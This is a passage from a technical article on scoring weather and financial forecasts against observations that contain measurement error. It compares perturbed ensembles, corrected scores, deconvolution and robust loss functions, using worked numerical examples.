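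### Wind speeds in Denmark and Ireland

Pinson and Hagedorn (2012) applied the same idea to wind in *Verification of the ECMWF ensemble forecasts of wind speed*. They had forecasts for up to six days ahead at 633 European weather stations in the winter of 2008–09. Because the calculation was slow, they allowed for observation error only at eight stations in Denmark and seven in Ireland.

They considered rounding error and instrument error. Stations report wind speed in whole metres per second, so rounding can shift a reading by up to 0.5 m/s either way. They assumed that instrument error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the top of the 0.1 to 0.5 m/s range they cite for calibrated anemometers. They added a random error of each kind to every recorded speed, set any negative speeds to zero, and scored the forecasts against the results. They did this 200 times and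 averaged the scores. Because each run uses definite wind speeds, this approach also works for diagrams that need a single observed value.

The continuous ranked probability score got worse, and the score that ignored observation error lay outside the range containing the middle 90% of the 200 results. Pinson and Hagedorn explain in an appendix that the squared error must also rise on average.

We can estimate that rise from the variance of the added errors, which is 0.25 + 1/12, or 0.33, if we ignore the rule about negative speeds. At the shortest lead time, the root-mean-square error averaged 2.1 m/s over all the stations. The added errors would raise a station's error from 2.1 m/s to √(2.1² + 0.33), or 2.18 m/s. But the station's records already contain errors of about this size. If those are independent of the forecasts, the forecast error against the true wind speed is √(2.1² − 0.33),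 or 2.02 m/s. Allowing for observation error should therefore have lowered the root-mean-square error, but adding more noise raised it.

Averaging over a larger sample reduces the random scatter between runs but not the upward shift, because every record gets the same extra variance. Pinson and Hagedorn expected observation error to be negligible in averages over more than 100 stations and a month of forecasts, which is true only of the scatter.

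Unlike Santos and Ghelli, they found almost no effect on reliability, and the diagrams from the 200 runs were practically indistinguishable. They suggest that the altered observations moved randomly between ensemble members without changing the overall counts much. The assumed errors were also small compared with the forecasts' own faults, including a general tendency to overestimate the wind at stations.

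### Counting the error twice

The wind result follows from a general problem with centring an error distribution on the record. Brehmer and Gneiting demonstrated it with a score suggested by Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012) in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, a paper on predicting peak winds. In a single sentence, Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir remark that one could easily introduce observation error into the continuous ranked probability score by replacing the step at the recorded value with a bell curve's cumulative distribution. If G is the distribution of the error, the score becomes

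∫ (F(x) − G(x − y))² dx

To find the optimal report, expand the square:

F(x)² − 2F(x)G(x − y) + G(x − y)²

The forecast F appears only in the first two terms. Now average over the readings y that the forecaster expects. The average of G(x − y) is the probability that a reading *plus a fresh random error* is at most x. Call this H(x). The expected score is then

∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx + a term that does not depend on F

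and the best forecast is H. It is the forecaster's belief about the reading, convolved with the error distribution. Honest forecasts, whether of the true value or of the reading, are too narrow to get the best score, so the score is improper.

Brehmer and Gneiting proved that the same thing happens when evaluators average any proper score over an error distribution centred on the record. The forecaster's belief convolved with that error distribution is always an optimal report, and it is the only optimal report if the original score is strictly proper. Choosing a better original score therefore doesn't help.

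Suppose a forecaster's belief about the true value is normal with a variance of 1, and the observation error has a variance of 0.5. The recorded values then have a variance of 1.5. Blurring each record again adds another 0.5, so the best-scoring forecast has a variance of 2. With lower scores better, the expected scores are:

| Variance of the forecast | Logarithmic score against the record | Logarithmic score averaged over the error distribution | Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir's score |
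| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (belief about the true value) | 1.669 | 1.919 | 0.419 |
| 1.5 (belief about the record) | 1.622 | 1.788 | 0.403 |
| 2 (the record blurred again) | 1.641 | 1.766 | 0.399 |

If evaluators make no adjustment for observation error, the best forecast already includes that error once, and averaging over the error distribution includes it again. A forecaster who reports the best-scoring distribution gives a 90% range that extends 2.33 either side of the centre and contains the true value 98% of the time.

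An unusually high reading is more likely than not to contain an upward error, so the true value is probably lower. It is therefore a mistake to treat the true value as equally likely to lie above or below the reading. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, avoid this by averaging over the true values that are likely given the reading, which requires knowing how true values are distributed.

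Counting the error twice can also put a no-skill predictor ahead of a skilful one. Keep the error variance at 0.5 and let the true values vary with a variance of 1. A constant forecaster issues this long-run distribution every time. An informed forecaster anticipates part of the variation and honestly reports the remaining variance of 0.4. Their expected logarithmic scores are:

| Scored against | Informed forecast | Constant forecast |
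| --- | --- | --- |
| The true value | 0.96 | 1.42 |
| The record | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| The error distribution around the record | 2.21 | 1.92 |

The informed forecaster is clearly better, and still scores better when the evaluator ignores the error. Trying to allow for the error puts the constant forecaster ahead. The logarithmic score is especially prone to this reversal because it heavily penalises outcomes far from a narrow forecast. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir's score ranks the two correctly here, giving 0.31 for the informed forecaster and 0.42 for the constant one.

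Brehmer and Gneiting's general repair for improper scores works here. The evaluator convolves each submitted forecast with the error distribution before scoring it, so forecasters no longer gain by widening their forecasts. But the repaired score rewards an honest forecast of the record, with a variance of 1.5 in the example, so anyone who wants a forecast of the true value must still account for the remaining error.

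### Too narrow or too wide

FluSight's multibin score rewarded forecasts that were too narrow. Averaging the logarithmic score over the possible outcomes rewards forecasts that are too wide, even if both scores use the same weeks. Take again the forecaster who thinks influenza is equally likely to peak in week 3, 4 or 5, with an allowance of one week either way. Instead of adding the three probabilities and taking the logarithm, as FluSight did, evaluators can take the logarithm of each probability and average the three. The best reports are:

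| Week | Belief | Best report for the logarithm of the sum | Best report for the average of the logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/9 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/9 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/9 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |

Adding the probabilities blurs the forecast, whereas averaging their logarithms blurs the observation. If the recorded peak is week 3, a third of the score depends on the probability given to week 2, and a forecaster who honestly gave that week no chance gets an infinite penalty. To avoid this, the forecaster has to widen the forecast to match the blurred observation, which puts a total of two ninths of the probability on weeks 2 and 6, when the forecaster is certain the peak will not occur.

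## Adding the error to the forecast or removing it from the score

A reading already contains one random error, so an evaluator who replaces it with a distribution adds a second. Evaluators can avoid this, without making the target easier to hit, by adding the observation error to the forecast instead or by correcting the score for that error.

### Adding the error to the forecast

If an evaluator passes any forecast that lies within the thermometer's margin of error, a less accurate thermometer makes the test easier. Suppose a forecaster predicts 18 °C, give or take 3 °C, and the thermometer reads 16.5 °C. If the thermometer is accurate to 0.2 °C, the forecast fails, even though the forecaster had allowed for the 1.5 °C difference. If the thermometer is accurate only to 5 °C, the forecast passes, and so does any other between 11.5 and 21.5 °C.

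It makes more sense to check whether the reading lies within the forecast's range. Here it does, and it hardly matters whether the thermometer is accurate to 0.2 or 0.1 °C. The thermometer's error matters only if it is large compared with the forecast's uncertainty, and then the evaluator should widen the forecast's range to allow for it.

With an ensemble forecast, evaluators can add a separate random error to each member before comparing the members with the record. This is the *perturbed-ensemble method*, and the earliest example that Bessac and Naveau cite is a 1996 paper by Anderson. In *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002) tested the method on the Lorenz model, a simple chaotic system of three equations. Each of their 60,000 simulated cases had 51 forecasts and one true outcome. If all 52 values come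 from the same distribution, the outcome should lie outside the range of the forecasts in 2 of every 52 cases, or 3.8%.

With error added to the observations, far more of them fell outside the ensemble's range, so the ensemble looked overconfident even though its spread was exactly right. Adding the same amount of error to each forecast made the rank histogram flat again, as it should be for a good ensemble.

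A flat histogram is not evidence of skill, though, because a forecast with no skill can produce one if its spread is right. In another of their experiments, the forecasts and observations were all random draws from the same bell curve. The histogram was almost flat, but comparing the stated probabilities with what happened showed no skill.

Saetra and colleagues also tried the method on ECMWF's ocean wave forecasts. At three days ahead, more than 25% of the wave heights recorded by buoys and platforms lay outside the ensemble. After they added a random error of about 12% of the wave height to each member, the share fell below 10%. Much of the apparent overconfidence therefore seems to have come from errors in the measurements. But the share was still well above 3.8%, so the ensemble's spread was probably somewhat too small as well.

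The error to add is hard to determine for rain, because it grows with the amount of rain and has a long tail. Ben Bouallegue, Haiden and colleagues (2020), in *Accounting for Representativeness in the Verification of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts*, estimated how rainfall at a single point differs from the average over the surrounding area. Their estimates from European rain gauges, American radar and a detailed weather model agreed well. They then drew a random point value for each ensemble member, which greatly changed the measured reliability and skill of ECMWF's rain forecasts. They also warn that a coarse model can look reliable against single gauges merely because its ensemble is too spread out for the area averages it is meant to predict.

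Adding the error to the forecast improves measured reliability because the forecast then describes the same quantity as the record. In the earlier temperature example, ignoring the thermometer's error produced a reliability penalty of 0.0033 and a resolution of 0.1024. Adding the error moves every probability towards 50%, which removes the penalty. Cases that had different probabilities still do, so the groups stay the same and the resolution remains 0.1024. The Brier score improves slightly, from 0.1509 to 0.1476. Candille and Talagrand also found better reliability and no significant change in resolution in their simulations.

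With this method, forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe about the true value. Suppose a forecaster's belief about the true value is Q, and adding the observation error turns it into Q\*. If the belief is right, the records follow Q\*, so a proper score has its best expected value when the altered forecast is Q\*, which is what reporting Q produces. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves this for proper scores in general.

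Normal distributions make it easy to check. If a forecast has mean m and variance v, its logarithmic score, leaving out a constant, is

½ ln v + (y − m)²/(2v)

with lower scores better. Suppose the true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the error variance w is 0.5, so the records have a variance of 1.5. An honest forecast with a variance of 1 has a variance of 1.5 after the evaluator adds the error, and scores 0.703 on average. A forecaster who allows for the error in advance and submits a variance of 1.5 ends up with 2, and scores 0.722.

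The score still depends on the instruments. That same honest forecast would score 0.500 with perfect instruments and 0.847 if w were 1. Rankings can depend on the instruments too. Ben Bouallegue (2018), in *On the impact of observation uncertainty on ensemble verification results*, argues that the quality of the observations should not affect the ranking of competing systems, and follows the perturbed-ensemble approach. But propriety only ensures that the ideal forecast wins, and real comparisons are between imperfect forecasts. Here are two, with the same true values and error as before:

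| Forecast | Score against the true value | Score against the record, error added to the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too narrow (mean 0, variance 0.3) | 1.065 | 0.826 |
| Biased (mean 1, variance 1) | 1.000 | 1.036 |

The biased forecast is better by this score, but the overconfident one ranks higher once the evaluator adds the observation error to both forecasts. The extra variance masks much of the overconfidence but does not reduce the bias.

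### Correcting the score

*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) raises two objections to scoring forecasts against imperfect records. Ordinary proper scores favour good forecasts of the record, so they can give a better score to the worse of two forecasts of the true value. They also vary with the quality of the observations, which can mask real changes in forecasting. Suppose a forecast's squared error against the true value falls from 1.0 to 0.8 over ten years, while the error variance of the records rises from 0.3 to 0.5 because cheaper instruments have come into use. The measured squared error is 1.3 at both the start and the end, so it does not show the improvement.

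Ferro's remedy is to correct the score so that, for any given true value, its average over the observations that might be recorded equals the ordinary score against the true value.

For a yes-or-no event, this takes two equations. Let r₀ be the chance that the record shows an event when none happened, and r₁ the chance that it misses an event that did happen. For a forecast probability p, let c₀ be the corrected score when the record says no and c₁ the corrected score when it says yes. If no event happened, the Brier score against the truth is p², and if one did, it is (1 − p)². So the corrected scores must satisfy

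(1 − r₀)c₀ + r₀c₁ = p²

r₁c₀ + (1 − r₁)c₁ = (1 − p)²

and the solution is

c₀ = [(1 − r₁)p² − r₀(1 − p)²] / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

c₁ = [(1 − r₀)(1 − p)² − r₁p²] / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

Ferro's data examples include forecasts of tornadoes and aircraft icing, and people supply many of the records for both. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* mentions mistakes in pilots' icing reports and in tornado spotting, and proposes estimating the error rates from "gold standard" data or expert opinion. In *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert combine an allowance for observation error with the costs of wrong decisions, because the costs of false alarms and misses can differ between users.

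For example, suppose tornado spotters never report a tornado that didn't happen but miss 20% of the real ones, so r₀ is 0 and r₁ is 0.2. On days when the true chance of a tornado is 50%, the records show one 40% of the time.

| Forecast | Brier score against the record | Corrected score if the record says no | Corrected score if the record says yes | Average corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
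| 50% (the true chance) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% (the recorded frequency) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Under the ordinary Brier score, a forecaster scores better by predicting what the spotters will report. The corrected score ranks the honest forecast higher, and each forecast's average corrected score matches what it would score against the truth.

Corrected scores are meaningful only as averages over many cases, and a single one can look odd. A forecast of 100% scores −0.25 when the spotters report a tornado and 1 when they miss it. If a tornado happened, these average 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0, the right score for a perfect forecast.

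The derivation assumes that the chance of a mistaken observation depends only on whether the event happened. That assumption often fails when the event is defined as crossing a threshold. On a day close to the heat record, the forecast is likely to be near 50%, and two datasets may easily disagree about whether the record was broken. On a cold day, the forecast is 0% and the datasets agree. A single pair of error rates is too high for the cold day and too low for the near-record day.

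Wessel and colleagues faced this problem when they corrected the Brier scores of machine-learned and physics-based forecasts of record heat. They let the error rates vary with the forecast probability, as *Uncertainties in the observational reference* (Ramon, Lledó and colleagues, 2023) had done for seasonal forecasts. The corrected score is still right on average but is no longer proper, because forecasters can change the error rates by changing their forecasts.

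The corrections were also large. The two datasets disagreed about so many records that the overall r₁ was about 0.5 or 0.6, depending on which dataset counted as true, and dividing by 1 − r₀ − r₁ roughly doubled any mistake in the estimates. Wessel and colleagues treat the corrected score as unreliable when 1 − r₀ − r₁ is below 0.05, because dividing by it then multiplies mistakes by more than 20. The station readings don't depend on these estimates, so they are better evidence for the machine-learned models' advantage than the corrected scores are.

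For normal forecasts, Ferro's correction is simpler. Observation error adds its variance w to the average squared error, as shown earlier, so the evaluator subtracts w:

½ ln v + [(y − m)² − w]/(2v)

With true values of variance 1 and w = 0.5, the average scores are:

| Forecast | Against the record | Corrected | Against the true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
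| Mean 0, variance 1.5 | 0.703 | 0.536 | 0.536 |

The wider forecast scores better against the record because it describes the record better, but after the correction the honest forecast of the true value scores better. The correction also gives the narrow and biased forecasts from the earlier table their true scores of 1.065 and 1.000, so it ranks them correctly. Because it subtracts the w that applies at the time, a change of instruments no longer changes the average score.

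The correction for this score needs only the variance of the error, whatever the shape of its distribution. But if the error is normal, no correction of this kind exists for the absolute error of a single-number forecast. This is because averaging over a normal error always produces a smooth curve, while |f − t|, the distance between the forecast f and the true value t, has a sharp corner at t = f. The continuous ranked probability score of a normal forecast has a simple correction if the forecast's variance is at least w, but it fails for narrower forecasts.

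### Correcting a table of hits and misses

In 2006, Bowler proposed a different correction for yes-or-no forecasts of an event. The evaluator collects the readings from every occasion when forecasters predicted the event. The distribution of these readings combines the distribution of the true values with the observation error, so the evaluator looks for a set of true values that would produce it. This is *deconvolution*, the reverse of adding the error. The evaluator does the same for the occasions when forecasters did not predict the event, and can then estimate how many forecasts were really right.

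Suppose forecasters predict winds above 10 m/s on 100 occasions and don't on another 100. The recorded speeds average 12 m/s in the first group and 7 m/s in the second, with a standard deviation of 2.5 m/s in each. All the distributions are normal. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.6 m/s, the figure Bowler assumed for winds measured by balloon, the true speeds in each group have a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 1.6²), or 1.92 m/s.

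| | From the records | After deconvolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong winds that were forecast | 79 | 85 |
| False alarms | 21 | 15 |
| Strong winds that were not forecast | 12 | 6 |
| Share of strong winds that were forecast | 87% | 94% |

In effect, the method assumes that some of the false alarms and missed events were measurement errors, without identifying which ones. It also requires the errors to be independent of the true wind speed, the forecast and each other, so it would not suit observations that share a fault.

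Bowler distinguishes deconvolution, which attributes the error to the observation, from adding the error to the forecast, which treats it as the forecast's own. Adding it is reasonable if the model can't represent local detail and the forecast is meant to describe conditions at the station. The choice doesn't matter for a rank histogram, but it does for a table of hits and misses. Adding noise to the forecast makes it worse at separating events from non-events, whereas deconvolution makes it look better.

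### Averaging over the likely true values

Bessac and Naveau average the score over the true values that are likely given the reading. To find those values, evaluators need a *prior*, the distribution they assign to the true value before seeing the reading.

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and w is 0.5. The average of the true value given a reading y is then

1/(1 + 0.5) × y = ⅔y

and its variance is 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or ⅓. A reading of 1.5 therefore suggests a true value of about 1. The score for a normal forecast is

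½ ln v + [(⅔y − m)² + ⅓]/(2v)

This avoids the double counting. The readings have a variance of 1.5, so ⅔y has a variance of 4/9 × 1.5 = ⅔. Adding the remaining ⅓ gives 1, which is the variance of both the true values and the best constant forecast. That forecast's average score is 0.500, the same as with Ferro's correction.

The advantage of Naveau and Bessac's score over Ferro's is that it varies less from case to case. They prove that its variance is never larger than that of Ferro's score. For the constant forecast in this example, their formula gives Ferro's score about five times the variance, so evaluators would need about five times as many cases to estimate the average score as precisely.

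Bessac and Naveau tested whether their score could distinguish a perfect forecast from a faulty one in samples of 1,000 simulated observations. It did about as well as a score computed from the true values, while the ordinary score, computed from the recorded values, led them to reject the perfect forecast too often. They also applied their method to hourly wind speeds from a station in Wisconsin in January 2012. The average logarithmic score improved from 1.97 to 1.81, close to the "ideal" value of 1.76, and its standard deviation fell from 1.52 to 1.15. Since nobody knew the true wind speeds, they calculated the ideal value from the same fitted distribution that they used as the prior. The agreement therefore shows that the calculation works if that distribution is right, but isn't independent evidence that the distribution is right.

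A more serious difficulty arises when forecasts change from day to day. The guarantee that the average score is right applies to a forecast that stays the same, as in the simulation. Take the informed and constant forecasters from the double-counting example, whose forecasts have variances of 0.4 and 1. With w at 0.5, their average logarithmic scores, again without the constant, are:

| Method | Informed forecast | Constant forecast |
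| --- | --- | --- |
| Scored against the true value | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Ferro's correction | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Error added to the forecast | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Bessac and Naveau, with the long-run distribution as the prior | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Bessac and Naveau, with a prior that includes the forecaster's information | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The constant forecast beats the informed one when the long-run distribution is the prior, because the prior pulls every reading a third of the way towards the long-run average, even on days when the forecaster had good reason to expect a high value. The informed forecaster could improve their score by hedging, moving the forecast a third of the way towards the average and increasing its variance from 0.4 to 0.73.

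A prior that changes with the circumstances solves this, as the last row shows. But evaluators then need to know each day what the best-informed forecaster knew, and if they take this from one of the competing forecasts, they assume that forecast is right. The method is precise and fair for constant forecasts, but Ferro's score is safer for comparing real forecasting systems because it needs no prior, even though its variance is larger.

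### If the error estimate is too large

All these methods need an estimate of the observation error. Overstating that error can make forecasts look better than they are, as can choosing a wide tolerance window.

Start with squared error. Suppose a constant reference forecast has a squared error of 1 against the true value, the informed forecaster has 0.4, and w is 0.5. The measured errors are 1.5 and 0.9. If the evaluator subtracts an assumed error variance a from both, the informed forecaster's skill is

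0.6/(1.5 − a)

which grows as a does.

| Assumed error variance | Informed forecast's skill | Constant forecast's skill | Constant forecast's skill if the reference is left uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The correct error estimate gives the true skill of 0.60. An estimate of 0.75 gives an apparent skill of 0.80, and a reader could not tell from the result that it is wrong. An estimate of 1.0 makes the forecast's corrected squared error negative and raises the skill above its maximum of 1, so the mistake is obvious. The constant forecast gains no skill if the evaluator corrects its score and the reference score in the same way. But if the reference score is an uncorrected figure from an older study, even the correct error estimate gives the constant forecast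 a skill of 0.33.

Overestimating the observation error also rewards overconfidence. Under the logarithmic score, the constant forecast that scores best has a variance of 1.5 − a, whether the evaluator adds the error to the forecast or uses Ferro's correction. With a = 1, that variance is 0.5, half the variance of the true values, and a 90% range based on this forecast would contain the true value only about 76% of the time. Underestimating the error rewards underconfidence. With a = 0.25, the best variance is 1.25.

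Overstating the observation error distorts the scores more under Ferro's correction than under the method of adding the error to the forecasts. Adding too much error makes the forecasts look more alike, so as a rises from 0.5 to 1, the informed forecaster's lead over the constant one shrinks slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23. Under Ferro's correction, the lead grows from 0.46 to 0.83 over the same range. Once a reaches 0.9, the informed forecaster's expected score under the correction improves without limit as the reported variance approaches zero. The constant forecaster, which has no skill, can benefit in the same way only once a reaches 1.5, which would badly overstate the error.

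Bessac and Naveau's score seems less sensitive to the assumed error variance, a. If the prior keeps its correct variance of 1, the best constant report with a = 1 has a variance of 0.88 instead of 0.5. But evaluators don't observe true values, so they may estimate the prior's variance by subtracting a from the variance of the records. The prior and the best report then both have a variance of 0.5, so the method provides no protection.

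Deconvolution is especially sensitive to overstating the measurement error. In the wind example, if we assume a standard deviation of 2.3 m/s for this error instead of the correct 1.6 m/s, the share of strong winds that forecasters seem to have predicted rises from 94% to 99.9%, and false alarms fall from 15 to 2. At 2.5 m/s, the assumed error explains all the variation within each group, and the forecasts look perfect. With a larger assumed error, no distribution of true values fits the records. A random forecaster still shows no skill, because the records have the same distribution whether or not that forecaster predicted strong winds.

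With yes-or-no events, the distortion pushes forecasters in one direction. If evaluators think that tornado spotters miss 40% of tornadoes when they really miss 20%, then on days with a true chance of 50%, the corrected Brier score is best for a forecast of 67%, which scores 0.22, while the honest forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

Saetra and colleagues simulated this mistake using an ensemble with far too little spread. They added error to its members, even though the observations they scored it against were perfect. A smaller share of observations then fell outside the ensemble, so it looked better than it was. A careful reader might notice the bump that appeared in the middle of the rank histogram, but someone who only counted the observations outside the ensemble would not.

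The same thing could have happened in their wave study, since the 12% error estimate came from a colleague's personal communication. They had better support for a similar test on the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, several kilometres up, because the results showed the pattern that real observation errors should produce. Allowing for error made the least difference over Europe, where dense observations keep the error small, and the most at short lead times, when forecasts are most accurate.

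An estimate is more convincing if it doesn't depend on the forecasts. Ben Bouallegue and colleagues, for example, use three datasets. Bowler mentions another approach, comparing pairs of stations at smaller and smaller distances. As the distance approaches zero, the true difference should disappear, and the average squared difference between the readings approaches 2w if the errors are independent. Faults that the stations share cancel out, so this method can understate the error.

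Evaluators can also account for uncertainty about the error variance. *Verification in the presence of observation errors* proposes logarithmic scores that allow for uncertainty in the size and bias of the observation errors as well as for the errors themselves. This avoids treating a rough guess as an exact number. But if most of the values assumed to be plausible are too high, the scores will still penalize overly narrow forecasts too little.

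## Whether the target is the true value or the recorded value

Ferro's correction favours the best forecast of the true value, while an ordinary proper score favours the best forecast of the recorded value. To choose between them, evaluators have to decide what forecasters should predict when the observations contain error, a question Jolliffe raised in 2017.

The two targets can require quite different forecasts. Suppose a forecaster expects tonight's minimum temperature on a road to be 1 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the roadside sensor's error also has a standard deviation of 1 °C. The chance of frost is 16%, but the chance that the sensor will read below zero is 24%.

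The best argument for forecasting the recorded value is that anyone can check the result. If the sensor reads below zero after 24% of the forecasts that gave this a 24% chance, the forecasts are reliable, and checking this doesn't require an estimate of the sensor's error. Some people also care about the reading itself, for instance when an insurance contract pays out based on it. On this view, the sensor's error is one more thing to predict, like the wind or the cloud cover. A forecaster who ignores it has made a worse forecast, and the scoring should not allow for the error.

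The argument for forecasting the true value is that roads freeze at the true temperature, so a highway manager deciding whether to spread salt needs the 16% forecast. If the council installed a perfect sensor, the forecast of the recorded value would drop from 24% to 16% without any change in the weather. Two neighbouring sensors of different quality would also need different forecasts. But when forecasts target the true value, evaluators have to correct the score for observation error, which requires a good estimate of that error.

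The true value seems to be the better target for public forecasts, and the recorded value seems better for contracts and contests. Neither target is a reason to count near misses as hits. The choice of target doesn't always affect which forecaster ranks first.

### When noise leaves the ranking alone

Economists have studied this most closely for *volatility*, which is how much an asset's price tends to move. A common measure is the variance of tomorrow's return, given what people know today. Nobody can observe this variance, even afterwards, because each day produces only one return, so economists score forecasts against a *proxy*, a recorded value that stands in for the true one. If returns average zero, the squared return is an unbiased proxy, meaning that on average it equals the true variance. It is also very noisy, with a standard deviation 1.4 times the true variance when returns are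 normally distributed.

Many researchers worried that a few extreme days would dominate the squared error, so they switched to other measures, such as the absolute error. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2007 working paper; journal article 2011) showed that this switch can rank worse forecasts above better ones.

Suppose the true variance is 0.5 on calm days and 1.5 on turbulent days, with equal numbers of each, and returns are normal. One forecaster always knows the variance exactly, and two others make constant forecasts. Their average errors are:

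| Forecast | Absolute error against the true variance | Absolute error against the squared return | Squared error against the true variance | Squared error against the squared return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exact variance each day | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 every day (the long-run average) | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.45 every day | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 3.05 |

Under absolute error, a constant forecast of 0.45 scores better than forecasting the true variance every time. Forecasting the median minimizes the expected absolute error, and squared returns are usually small and occasionally very large, so their median is only 45% of their mean. The forecaster who knows the true variance could win by multiplying every forecast by 0.45, which would lower the average error to 0.86 but make every forecast less than half the true variance. Squared error ranks the three forecasters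 correctly and preserves the gaps between their scores, because the noise adds 2.50 to each score.

Patton worked out the optimal report for each of several measures. The next table gives these reports as multiples of the true variance, assuming normal returns and constant volatility within each day. The last two columns use a better proxy, the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day.

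| Measure of error | Squared daily return | Half-hourly returns | Five-minute returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Squared error of the logarithms | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Squared proportional error | 3.00 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

With daily returns, the forecast that scores best ranges from about a quarter of the true variance to three times that variance, depending on the measure. This helps explain why studies that used several of these measures kept finding that the best forecast changed from one measure to another. Better proxies remove most of the distortion, but they require frequent, reliable price data, which exist only for some assets.

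Measures such as absolute error are fine for anyone whose target is the recorded value. Patton notes that someone whose losses depend on the absolute difference between the forecast and the squared return should want a forecast of 0.45 times the variance.

### The condition and why it works

Patton calls a loss function (a scoring rule for single-number forecasts) *robust* if it ranks any two forecasts the same way on average, whether it scores them against the true value or any unbiased proxy for it. The proxy must be unbiased given what the forecasters knew, so that they could not have predicted whether it would be too high or too low.

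Under some technical conditions, a loss is robust exactly when it has the form

L(f, y) = B(y) + A(f) + A′(f)(y − f)

where f is the forecast, y is the recorded value, and A is a function whose slope A′ always falls as f rises. Squared error fits, with A(f) = −f² and B(y) = y². So does a loss known as QLIKE, log f + y/f, which penalises forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. Squared error is the only robust loss that depends solely on the difference between forecast and record.

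These losses work because B(y) cancels when one forecast's loss is subtracted from another's, leaving a straight line in y. The average of a straight line depends only on the average of y, which is the same for the record as for the truth, so noise can't change the expected difference. With absolute error, the difference between two losses has bends, so the spread of the noise matters as well as its average.

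The proof in the other direction starts from the fact that the best forecast of a known true value is that value. If the loss is robust, that value must also be the best forecast against every unbiased proxy. These proxies have only their mean in common, so the best forecast must always be the mean. The slope of the loss with respect to f must therefore be (y − f) times a function of f alone, and integrating it gives the formula above.

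Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021) proved a more general version in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*. Without assuming that forecasters were trying to predict a mean, they found that the mean is the only target for which unbiased noise always preserves the ranking. Any loss that preserves the ranking also preserves the size of the expected gap. The mean is therefore safer than the median for comparing forecasts against noisy records, even though statisticians usually prefer the median when data contain errors because a few extreme values hardly move it.

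They warn that comparisons of inflation and GDP forecasts by absolute error deserve "extreme caution", but their own simulation suggests that the problem can be small when the noise is symmetrical. They constructed two forecasts with equal absolute errors against the true values, one with random noise and the other with a constant bias. Adding normal errors with half the variance of the series gave the biased forecast a lead of 0.005, less than half a percent of either forecast's average error. They showed this effect with samples of 5,000 to 20,000, far more than the number of quarters in any GDP series. The problem is much larger in the volatility example because squared returns are so skewed.

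Two robust losses can produce completely contradictory rankings, which is why Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, challenge the practice of relying on such losses alone. Suppose the true variance is 1 and two forecasters predict 0.5 and 1.6. The forecast of 0.5 scores better under squared error, with a penalty of 0.25 against 0.36, but 1.6 scores better under QLIKE, with 1.10 against 1.31. This example has no noise. The rankings differ because the two losses weigh under- and over-prediction differently, and a perfect record wouldn't change that. Robustness guarantees only that noise won't change the ranking a given loss would have produced without it.

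The assumption that observation errors are unbiased does not always hold. If a rain gauge always reads 10% low, a forecast of 9 mm will score better than a correct forecast of 10 mm, even under squared error. The assumption also fails when the observations share the forecast's errors, as gridded weather analyses sometimes do.

For yes-or-no events too, squared error usually doesn't favor the true probability when the record contains errors. The roadside sensor is unbiased for temperature, but it reads below zero 24% of the time when the chance of frost is 16%. Under the Brier score, which is a squared error, a forecast of 24% therefore scores better on average than a forecast of 16%. The sensor's errors about frost don't average zero as its temperature errors do. When frost is certain, for example, the record can be wrong only by missing it.

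### Forecasts of a whole distribution

For forecasts of a whole distribution, the choice of target always changes the ranking in at least one comparison. Under any strictly proper score, a forecaster who reports the exact distribution of the true value scores better on average against the true value than one who reports the exact distribution of the recorded value, and the ranking reverses when both are scored against the recorded value. Hoga and Dimitriadis derive this for the continuous ranked probability score and conclude that exact robustness seems unattainable for distribution forecasts.

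Kleen (2024), in *Scaling and measurement error sensitivity of scoring rules for distribution forecasts*, found that gross measurement error affects forecast rankings less under the continuous ranked probability score than under the logarithmic score. Kleen supports this theoretical result with simulations modelled on US GDP revisions and market volatility, and with forecasts for the companies in the S&P 100 share index.

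A simple case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but one record in every hundred is wrong by 10 units because of a typing error, equally often upwards and downwards. One forecaster reports the correct distribution and another reports a standard deviation of 2, which is far too cautious. Lower scores are better:

| Forecast | Logarithmic score, true value | Logarithmic score, record | Continuous ranked probability score, true value | Continuous ranked probability score, record |
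| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct (standard deviation 1) | 1.42 | 1.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Too wide (standard deviation 2) | 1.74 | 1.86 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

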